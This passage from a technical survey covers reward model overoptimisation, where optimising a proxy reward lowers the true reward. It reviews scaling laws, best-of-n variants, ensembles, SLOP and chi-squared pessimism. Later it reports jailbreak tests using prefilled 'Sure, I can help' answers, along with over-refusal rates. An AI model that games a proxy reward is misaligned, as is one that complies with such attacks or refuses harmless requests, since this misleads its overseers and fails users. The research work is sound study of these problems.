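Earlier papers had reported this fall in passing, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

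Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the fitted curves are

Best-of-n: d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. A curve that peaks at n = 100 would therefore take about 5 million candidates to return to the starting policy's level. For reinforcement learning, the curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

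Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. As the proxy grew, the gold score peaked higher and b fell smoothly. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

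Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it suggests that the penalty helps mainly by limiting how far the policy moves.

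The same curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fit with half the error of a quadratic.

A gold reward model makes these experiments affordable, but it is also a language model trained on human labels. Its errors may resemble the proxy's, and researchers can't use it to find cases where the labels themselves favor the wrong behavior.

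### How far the preference data can take a sampler

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

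σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), is the square-root formula for the reward-tilted distribution. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others.

They also construct a case in which the gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), so the upper and lower bounds on the gain differ by a factor of at most about √2. But this still leaves a wide range for n. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the useful KL limit is between 6.7 and 13.3 nats, or between about 2,100 and 1.6 million candidates for best-of-n. The bound also levels off as K grows, so it explains why the true reward has a ceiling but not why it would fall.

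Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward closely followed a straight line in √log M. For the smallest proxy, this line explained 99.2% of the variance and a line in log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies trained on noiseless labels. The experiment therefore shows that returns to extra data diminish very quickly, but it gives weaker support for the exact formula.

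### Does the true reward always turn?

Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", about how the average true reward changes as steering gets stronger. According to the theorem, it either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem assumes the following:

- Every response has a different proxy score. Each score can then be replaced by its percentile u among reference responses.
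- Stronger steering favours higher percentiles. For any two strengths, the stronger sampler's density divided by the weaker one's increases with u. Best-of-n meets this condition because its density is n uⁿ⁻¹.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to the steering strength is continuous in u and increases with u.
- The true reward is bounded.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes by whether the true reward rises or falls as the proxy score increases at each end of the score range.

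| Regime | At the lowest scores | At the highest scores | True reward as steering strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward "grokking" | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Keeps falling |

A proxy that ranks responses correctly at the top of its range can improve the output at every n, so a decline isn't inevitable, despite the theorem's title.

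The theorem is also too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and for those above the 99th, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward of best-of-n is 0.41 at n = 1, 0.63 at n = 3, 0.29 at n = 25 and 0.63 again at n = 100, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function of the percentile to a function that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, as in the example with 1% worthless responses.

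The test based on the two ends of the range also fails when the formula's turning point lies below n = 1, where best-of-n starts. If the true reward rises at a steady rate over the lowest tenth of the percentiles and falls at the same rate over the rest, every n above 1 gives worse output than n = 1, but the table would classify this case as reward hacking.

### Best-of-Poisson

If the true reward has a peak, the sampler needs a way to stop near it. Best-of-n can only change its strength in whole steps, and the step from n = 1 to n = 2 is large. Soft best-of-n can change smoothly but has two settings. Best-of-Poisson has one setting, μ, which can be any positive number:

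1. Draw a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and add 1.
2. Run best-of-n with that number of candidates.

For uniform scores, the winner falls below percentile u only if every candidate does. The one guaranteed candidate does so with probability u, and all the extra ones do so with probability exp(−μ(1 − u)). Multiplying these and differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

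(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1))

For uniform scores u, the reward-tilted distribution is proportional to exp(u/β), which is similar in shape to the Best-of-Poisson distribution. Khalaf and colleagues computed the KL divergence of each from the reference at the same average score. Best-of-Poisson's divergence was never more than 0.007 nats above that of the reward-tilted distribution, which is the optimum.

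Ordinary best-of-n is also close to the optimum for uniform scores, with an excess KL of about 0.02 nats at n = 2 and 0.005 at n = 10. Best-of-Poisson needs about 2.4 candidates on average to match the average score of best-of-2. Its main advantage is finer control over how strongly it optimizes the reward.

Real reward-model scores are rarely uniformly distributed. Converting them to percentiles makes them uniform but discards how far apart they were. Best-of-Poisson then approximates the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence, which differs from the reward-tilted distribution for the original scores.

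### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the strength at which the true reward peaks. It needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and true rewards, which could come from a stronger model acting as a judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and then finds the setting at which the derivative of the average true reward is zero. For best-of-n, it solves

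∫ r_true(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

and rounds n to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, the derivative is zero when the true reward and the percentile have zero covariance among the responses that the sampler returns. At that point, a slightly stronger preference for high scores no longer raises the true reward.

The method doesn't need the generator's probabilities, and an operator has to run it only once for a given setup. But finding a zero of the derivative is reliable only if the curve has a single peak. In the example that turns twice, the algorithm could stop at the low point near n = 25. The same labelled responses are enough to estimate the whole curve, because each n simply gives them different weights. An operator can therefore compute the average true reward at every n and take the best one, without relying on the theorem. (Inference-Time Pessimism, which the next section covers,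 limits steering in a different way.)

In the first of two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except in the top part of its range, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. The true reward under best-of-n and best-of-Poisson rose and then fell, as the design guaranteed. When the corruption covered only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the best β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. At n = 50, best-of-n has a 92% chance of drawing at least one corrupted response.

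The second experiment used trained proxies. The data contained 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold standard was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored every response. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with either accurate labels or 25% of the labels wrong, and used them to score the responses to 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning n, μ or β stopped the sampler at the peak. Some proxies disagreed with the gold model so badly that the best setting was no steering at all, so tuning could only prevent harm.

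### Heavy-tailed errors

Limiting the KL divergence is meant to limit the damage from reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

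Suppose the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance that a response scores above t. A policy that returns a response scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead returns a response scoring above a million once in 100,000 cases, the gain is still about 15 points, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. By returning even higher-scoring responses even more rarely, a policy can achieve any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the true reward stays at the reference policy's level, because almost all responses are unchanged.

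Suppose instead that the scores are light-tailed, with a chance of exp(−t) of scoring above t. The same two policies each gain about 10 points, but both are about 10 nats from the reference. For light-tailed scores, a limit on KL also limits the average score.

A heavy upper tail also makes Z, the average of exp(r/β), infinite at every β, so the reward-tilted distribution doesn't exist. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result for samplers that accept only responses scoring above a threshold. If independent errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of accepted responses returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. This happens because extreme scores almost always come from one huge error, and so are no evidence of quality.

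They prove that light-tailed, independent errors are far less harmful. The reason is simple for the reward-tilted distribution. If the score is the true reward plus an error, then

exp(score/β) = exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β)

When the reward model's error is independent of the true reward, the target distribution tilts each one separately. The true reward then has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, and the error only adds KL divergence from the reference policy without improving the true reward. This result requires exp(error/β) to have a finite average at every β, which holds for normal errors but not for errors with an exponential tail.

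Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to real reward models by examining two open ones, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Pythia's scores for random strings of tokens were also roughly normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. They also searched for token sequences with extreme Starling scores. The highest-scoring one was only 1.9 points above the average, and the Llama model would almost never write it. Returning it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model and add about 0.02 to the average score.

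This makes catastrophic failure seem less likely in those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and later reward models may differ. Limiting the range of the scores would also rule out infinite rewards, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this distorts the objective when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, such as profit from trading.

Light tails also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is that error and quality aren't independent. In one of their examples, the reward model makes normally distributed errors on mediocre responses, whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and scores all others correctly. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come almost entirely from overrated mediocre responses, so strong selection can't push the average true reward far. (They put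 its limit at 0, but the formula gives 1, because a response near the top of the mediocre range needs a smaller error to reach a high score.)

### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, comparing several of them can expose an overestimate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score (worst-case), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted).

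For example, suppose the five models score response A 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2, and response B 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 7.0. B has the higher mean, 2.2 to 2.0, because of one extreme score. A scores higher under the worst-case rule, by 1.8 to 0.8. With a variance weight of 0.5, A also scores higher under the uncertainty-weighted rule, by 1.99 to −0.69.

The tests used a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in the main comparison, 44-million-parameter proxies. With accurate labels, all three rules improved the final gold score of best-of-12,500 by about 30% over the average single proxy. With 25% of the labels wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

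Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the reference, where the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the remaining over-optimisation and left the gold score almost unchanged. With a single proxy, preventing over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

Coste and colleagues conclude that conservative ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-n. Their tests support this only for the range of n they covered and for errors on which the five models disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles beat single reward models but did not eliminate reward hacking. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning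 seeds, but some errors remained because every member made them. For example, if all the models in an ensemble overrate long answers, even the lowest of their scores is too high.

An ensemble of five also requires five scores per candidate. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less computation, including one network with several output layers, small trainable additions to a shared network, and a single model whose weights are the average of several models' weights. Sharing a network reduces computation, but it may also make the members' errors more alike.

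### Calibrating the generator and the ensemble together

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each of m models measures the advantage of a correct answer over an incorrect one, with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of η between any two models. If the scores are normally distributed and the models are combined with equal weights, the correct answer wins with probability

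Φ( √( m / (1 + η(m − 1)) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One model is right 84% of the time. Five independent models are right 98.7% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 this drops to 90%. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models can't exceed 92%.

SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, adjusts the weight of every model in the ensemble, including the generator. With one reward model, its target is

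π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α × exp(r(y)/β)

An α above 1 gives more weight to responses to which the generator already assigns high probability. When α is 0, the generator's probabilities don't affect the target. The researchers call changing α adjusting the reference policy's temperature, but it differs from dividing each token's logits by a constant because it acts on the probability of the whole response. To approximate the target, the sampler runs soft best-of-n with the adjusted reward r(y) + β(α − 1) log π_ref(y). Each additional reward model or language model adds a weighted score.

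The algorithm learns the weights from a set of prompts with known true rewards. It draws candidate responses for each prompt and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to increase the average true reward of the selected responses. Weights can be negative, which is useful when a reward model is wrong more often than chance.

The first test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model. LLaVA alone answered 63.4% correctly when sampling and 66.1% when always taking its most likely answer. The researchers paired it with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, and calibrated the weights on 200 questions. SLOP mostly followed the reward when the reward model was accurate, and relied more on LLaVA as the reward model got worse. When the reward model's accuracy was below 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, SLOP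 gave the reward a negative weight and still gained from it. A version with α fixed at 1 and only positive reward weights, which the researchers describe as essentially HedgeTune, ignored such a reward model.

The second test combined four small language models on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, with no separate reward model. One model generated up to 200 candidates, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy averaged over different numbers of candidates. The best-of-n column shows accuracy under the best of several scoring rules.

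| Generator | Single sample | Best-of-n | SLOP, sampling | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

SLOP beat the best best-of-n rule by at most 3.4 points, and this lead disappeared with the strongest generator. Much of the improvement over a single sample seems to come from using Phi-3.5 to choose among weaker models' answers. With Gemma as the generator, Phi-3.5's weight was 33.9, and the next largest weight was 10.2. But a single sample from Phi-3.5 was more accurate than any selection from the other three models' candidates.

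The tests covered only questions with checkable answers, where 200 true labels are easy to get. For qualities such as helpfulness or safety, the calibration labels would have to come from people or another imperfect model. The researchers warn that a misaligned calibration signal could amplify undesirable behaviour.

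## How much depends on what the generator already produces

A method that draws complete responses from the generator can only return a response the generator has produced. Suppose the one good answer to a prompt has a reference probability of one in a million. A thousand draws include it about 0.1% of the time, a million draws about 63% of the time, and three million about 95% of the time. A perfect reward model doesn't change these figures, because it can only score answers that the sampler has drawn. The reward-tilted distribution may give this answer more than 99% of its probability, but the sampler still needs about a million draws to find it once.

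Sriraman and Block (2026) prove a general version in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. For any M of at least 2, there are cases where the reward model is exact and a better policy makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference does. In these cases, any method that only draws and scores complete responses still needs about M draws, up to logarithmic factors, to come close to the better policy.

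A sampler that works step by step can need far fewer draws than one that samples whole answers, provided it has reliable scores for unfinished text. If a one-in-a-million answer consists of ten steps, each of which the generator gets right a quarter of the time, about 40 single-step draws are enough.

### Measuring coverage and reward error

Coverage is how much probability the reference policy already gives to the responses a better policy would choose. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how coverage and errors in the reward model together limit a sampler. The paper fixes a prompt and assumes that the true reward and the reward model's score both lie between 0 and R_max. It compares the sampler with a better policy, q, and defines regret as q's average true reward minus the sampler's.

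Their coverage coefficient is

C = E[ q(y) / π_ref(y) ], averaged over responses y drawn from q

A large C means poor coverage. C equals 1 if q is the reference policy. If q samples at random from the reference policy's correct answers, which have total probability p, then C is 1/p, or a million in the example above. In the earlier three-response example, C is 4.0 when q is the reward-tilted distribution at β = 1.

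The error of the reward model r̂ is its mean squared difference from the true reward r_true:

ε² = E[ (r̂(y) − r_true(y))² ], averaged over responses y drawn from π_ref

This average gives little weight to errors on rare responses. An ε of 0.05 could mean that every score is off by 0.05, or that the scores are perfect except for one response in 400, which the reward model overrates by a full point. ε is the same in both cases, but only the first reward model is safe to optimise hard.

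### A limit for every method

Huang and colleagues prove that no sampler can guarantee a regret below

¼ √(C ε²)

however much computation it uses. More precisely, for any sampler and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is some true reward, some reward model with error at most ε and some q with coverage coefficient at most C for which the regret is at least this large. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 at C = 16 and 0.25 at C = 400.

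C matters because the reward model's error on the responses q chooses can be √C times as large as ε. For example, suppose q chooses only from a set of responses with a total reference probability of 1/16. If the reward model is wrong by 0.2 on that set and exact elsewhere, then ε² is 0.04/16 = 0.0025, so ε is only 0.05. Drawing more samples doesn't reveal the error, because the sampler has no access to the true reward.

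This is a worst case. A reward model whose errors fall on poor responses with low scores would do no harm.

### The two-term bound for best-of-n

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bound the regret by a sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, they are

R_max C / n + √(n ε²)

The first term is the regret from not having drawn a good enough response, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the regret from the reward model's errors. Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely as under the reference policy, so the reward model's average squared error on the selected responses can be up to n times ε², and its average error up to √(n ε²). At ε = 0.05, this term is 0.2 for n = 16 and 1 for n = 400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at n = 400.

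With C = 10 and R_max = 1, the terms are as follows. The omitted constants mean that only the pattern is informative.

| n | Not drawing a good response | Reward model errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 54 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

At the best n, the regret bound for best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the limit for all methods is proportional to ε. If the error falls to an eighth, the limit for all methods also falls to an eighth, but the bound for best-of-n falls only to a quarter. Huang and colleagues show that a tighter proof couldn't remove this gap, because for every n there is a case with good coverage where best-of-n has a regret of about ε^(2/3). The bad case can be different for each n, so the theorem doesn't rule out finding a good n for a particular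 task by testing.

In best-of-n, n is both the compute budget and the only regulariser. Increasing n makes good responses more likely to turn up, but it also weakens the limit on how much the sampler relies on the reward model. The best n also depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt and are usually unknown. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies how to estimate the average reward of best-of-n from logged data and use the estimates to choose n with statistical guarantees.

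Best-of-n does better when no response is much more likely under q than under the reference. Let C_max be the largest value of q(y)/π_ref(y). With n around C_max log(R_max/ε), the regret is at most about √(C_max ε²), again up to a logarithmic factor, so it is proportional to ε. When answers are either right or wrong and q samples at random from the right ones, the ratio is 1/p for every right answer, so C_max equals C and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

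In other cases, C_max can be far larger than C. Suppose q behaves like the reference policy, except that once in a thousand responses it gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million. Then C_max is 1,000, while C is only about 2.

### The χ² penalty

Inference-Time Pessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

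D(π‖π_ref) = ½ E[ (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² ], averaged over responses y drawn from π_ref

The χ² divergence equals ½(C_π − 1), where C_π is the coverage coefficient of the sampler's own policy. The average error of the reward model under a policy π is at most √(C_π ε²), so a χ² penalty directly limits this error. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it penalizes large ratios much less. If a policy gives 10% of its probability to responses that it has made 1,000 times as likely, those responses add about 0.7 nats to the KL divergence but 50 to the χ² divergence.

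The method aims for the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the χ² divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives a probability ratio that is linear in the score, and a negative probability is impossible, so the optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × relu( (r̂(y) − λ) / β )

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The constant λ makes the probabilities add to one. It also acts as a threshold, because the policy never returns a response that scores below λ.

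In the three-response example, the reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and the scores are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, λ is −0.6, the weights are 0.6, 1.6 and 3.6, and the new probabilities are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18. At β = 0.25, λ rises to 0.5, and the policy gives the first response zero probability and the other two 0.5 each. The KL-regularised target at the same β gives the highest-scoring response a probability of 0.998.

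### Inference-Time Pessimism step by step

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which relu((r̂ − λ)/β) averages 1 over these responses.
3. Go through the responses one at a time, accepting each with probability relu(r̂ − λ) / (R_max − λ). Return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, with β = 0.1 and R_max = 1. If all four scores are above λ, the average weight is (0.525 − λ)/0.1, which equals 1 when λ = 0.425. But 0.2 is below that, so we drop it and solve again, which gives λ = 0.5. Since 0.4 is below 0.5, we drop it too and get λ = 0.55, which is below both remaining scores. The responses scoring 0.6 and 0.9 have weights of 0.5 and 3.5, and the sampler accepts them with probabilities of 0.11 and 0.78. Sorting the scores makes this search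 fast even for thousands of responses.

The number of draws it takes depends on the largest probability ratio, which here is (R_max − λ)/β. Since scores are never negative, λ can't be below −β, and the ratio can't exceed R_max/β + 1. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 21. For the KL-regularised target, the ratio is exp(r̂/β)/Z, which can approach exp(R_max/β), or about 490 million, when almost all other responses score near zero. (Huang and colleagues print exp(R_max/β) as a lower limit on the largest ratio. For non-negative rewards it is an upper limit, because Z is at least 1.)

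The χ² method saves this computation by rarely returning very rare responses, even when they score highly. Suppose the one-in-a-million answer scores 1, everything else scores 0 and β is 0.05. The KL-regularised target returns that answer 99.8% of the time, and the χ² target returns it about 21 times in a million. The lower rate is sensible if the reward model may be wrong, because overrating that one answer by a full point would add only 0.000001 to ε², so a small ε² doesn't rule out such an error. If the reward model is right, the χ² method almost always misses the best answer.

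### What the guarantee assumes about β

Once n is somewhat larger than R_max/β, the regret of Inference-Time Pessimism is, up to constants, at most

√(C ε²) + β C + ε²/β

None of these terms grows with n. Extra draws can still reduce quality if the sampler was doing better than the bound, but not below the guaranteed level. At β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √(C ε²), which matches the limit for all methods up to a constant.

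Setting β this way requires knowing C and ε, and an operator normally knows neither. With C = 10 and ε = 0.05, the best β is about 0.016, and each of the last two terms is about 0.16. If β is ten times too large or too small, one of them rises to 1.6, and the guarantee is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. So the method still needs tuning. Its advantage is that β controls the trust in the reward model, while n only controls the computation. Huang and colleagues suggest tuning β and making n as large as the budget allows.

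The theoretical advantage over best-of-n is also small unless the reward model is very accurate. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds at C = 10 and ε = 0.05 are 0.47 for Inference-Time Pessimism and 0.55 for best-of-n with the best choice of n. At ε = 0.0005, they fall to 0.005 and 0.026.

### The experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, and 512 problems from MATH. They used five generators with between 2 and 7 billion parameters and four reward models, ranging from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ArMo-RM, with 8 billion. For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 responses and ran both methods on random subsets of them.

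The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unsteered generator, so a rise from 40% to 50% correct counts as +25%. Both methods could use up to 8,192 responses.

| Generator and test | OASST, Pessimism | OASST, best-of-n | ArMo-RM, Pessimism | ArMo-RM, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | +0.9 | −5.6 | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.4 | +3.3 | +26.7 | +21.7 |
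| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +10.3 | −20.1 | +91.4 | +102.1 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | +5.2 | −4.4 | +29.7 | +30.5 |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-n usually did worse than no steering, while Inference-Time Pessimism avoided that loss and sometimes gained a little. With ArMo-RM, best-of-n often did as well or better, and its lead for Mistral on GSM8K was far larger than the standard errors. On MMLU, the standard errors were mostly between 5 and 10 points, too large to separate the methods.

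The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers used the best β for it but kept n fixed at 8,192 draws for best-of-n. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well as the new method. They attribute this to the tests having answers that are either right or wrong, for which C and C_max are equal. They expect a bigger difference when the quality of a whole proof counts, but did not test this. A small trial on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to show a difference.

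One GSM8K problem shows how caution can reduce accuracy. The researchers plotted the scores of all Gemma-2-2B's answers to it. Under ArMo-RM, the highest-scoring answer was correct, so best-of-n would always succeed with enough draws, but Inference-Time Pessimism would still sometimes return a lower-scoring answer.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports a separate test on the same three benchmarks and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually lost true reward as n grew. Inference-Time Pessimism did not, but it stopped improving early. The formula may be part of the reason. Hsu and colleagues write the weight as proportional to r̂, without subtracting λ. In that form, a response scoring 0.9 is only 1.5 times as favoured as one scoring 0.6, whatever the penalty weight. Subtracting λ made it seven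 times as favoured in the four-response example. If their experiments used the simpler formula, they tested a weaker form of steering than the one Huang and colleagues proposed.

Their own method, Best-of-Tails, chooses a penalty between KL and χ² for each prompt. The penalty is closer to χ² when many responses score near the maximum, because aggressive selection then has little to gain, and closer to KL when high scores are rare. They report higher peak true reward than Inference-Time Pessimism, without the decline seen in best-of-n. The method estimates the distribution from the top √n scores, and they warn that this estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

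### Is best-of-n really suboptimal?

Sriraman and Block argue that the case against best-of-n in the 2025 paper, which Block co-wrote, depends on measuring success by average reward. Like Gui and colleagues, they use the win rate against the reference policy instead. They measure the reward model's error as the probability, ε_pair, that it ranks two reference responses differently from the true reward. On this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. For every c above 1, there are cases where Inference-Time Pessimism at its best β has c times the regret of their own variant of best-of-n.

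That variant has a setting M alongside n and returns a random response from the top n/M by score. With M = 16, it picks from the best 4 of 64 responses, or the best 100 of 1,600. As n grows, it approaches the reference policy restricted to the top sixteenth of scores, so no response becomes more than about 16 times as likely as under the reference policy, and more draws do no harm. This is a threshold rule with the threshold set by rank. The regret bound includes a term M ε_pair, so the operator still has to choose M without knowing the error.

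Win rate is a reasonable measure of summary quality but a poor one for rare, serious failures. A 1% chance of a dangerous answer lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point, however dangerous the answer is, while the average reward can fall by much more.

### Changing what the generator proposes

None of these selection rules makes a good response easier to draw, but improving the reference policy can. If the policy gives the good answer a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a thousand draws are about as likely to include it as a million were before. Hsu and colleagues list several ways to improve the policy: fine-tuning it on responses chosen by best-of-n, training it with the later selection step in mind, and putting examples in the prompt. The first two change the weights, while examples in the prompt change the distribution and leave the weights fixed.

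A second way is to insert tokens that the generator might not have chosen. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* proposes GGRO, which does this where the generator is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p. A threshold of 1.5 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 4.5 tokens.

1. The generator writes a segment, always taking its most likely token, until the entropy exceeds the threshold.
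2. The sampler computes the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to the segment's tokens. This estimates how the score would change if another token replaced the first one.
3. It puts the most promising token at the start of the segment, and the generator writes a new continuation.
4. After up to eight such rounds, the reward model scores all the versions, and the sampler keeps the best and moves on to the next segment.

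(The printed formula has a minus sign that would select the token expected to lower the score most. The accompanying description makes clear that the aim is to raise it.)

GGRO can use the gradient to find a token without sampling it first, so it can reach text that the generator rarely writes. The hardest test made use of this with harmful requests whose answers already began with "Sure, I can help with that." This opening makes a refusal less likely, so best-of-n has fewer safe answers to choose from. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

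| Method | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness score (of 10) | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 92.0% | 51.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |

GGRO clearly helped against the attacks, but it refused more harmless requests than best-of-64, including one for Minnie Mouse's home address. Its lead on the other tests was small. In direct comparisons of helpfulness, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred GGRO's response 45.3% of the time and best-of-64's 44.7%. With Llama 3.2 3B and a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced the attack success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%. With Qwen3-8B, GGRO reduced the rate from 25% to 11% on 100 prompts, while best-of-64 reduced it to 14%.

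An ablation with Llama 3.1 8B supports the coverage explanation. When the sampler drew candidate segments from the generator instead of using gradients, 38% of attacks succeeded, compared with 26% for the full method. The same change lowered scores on the question sets by only one or two points. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the unsteered generator was right on only 44% of MMLU-Pro questions, about as often as it gave a safe answer to an attack.

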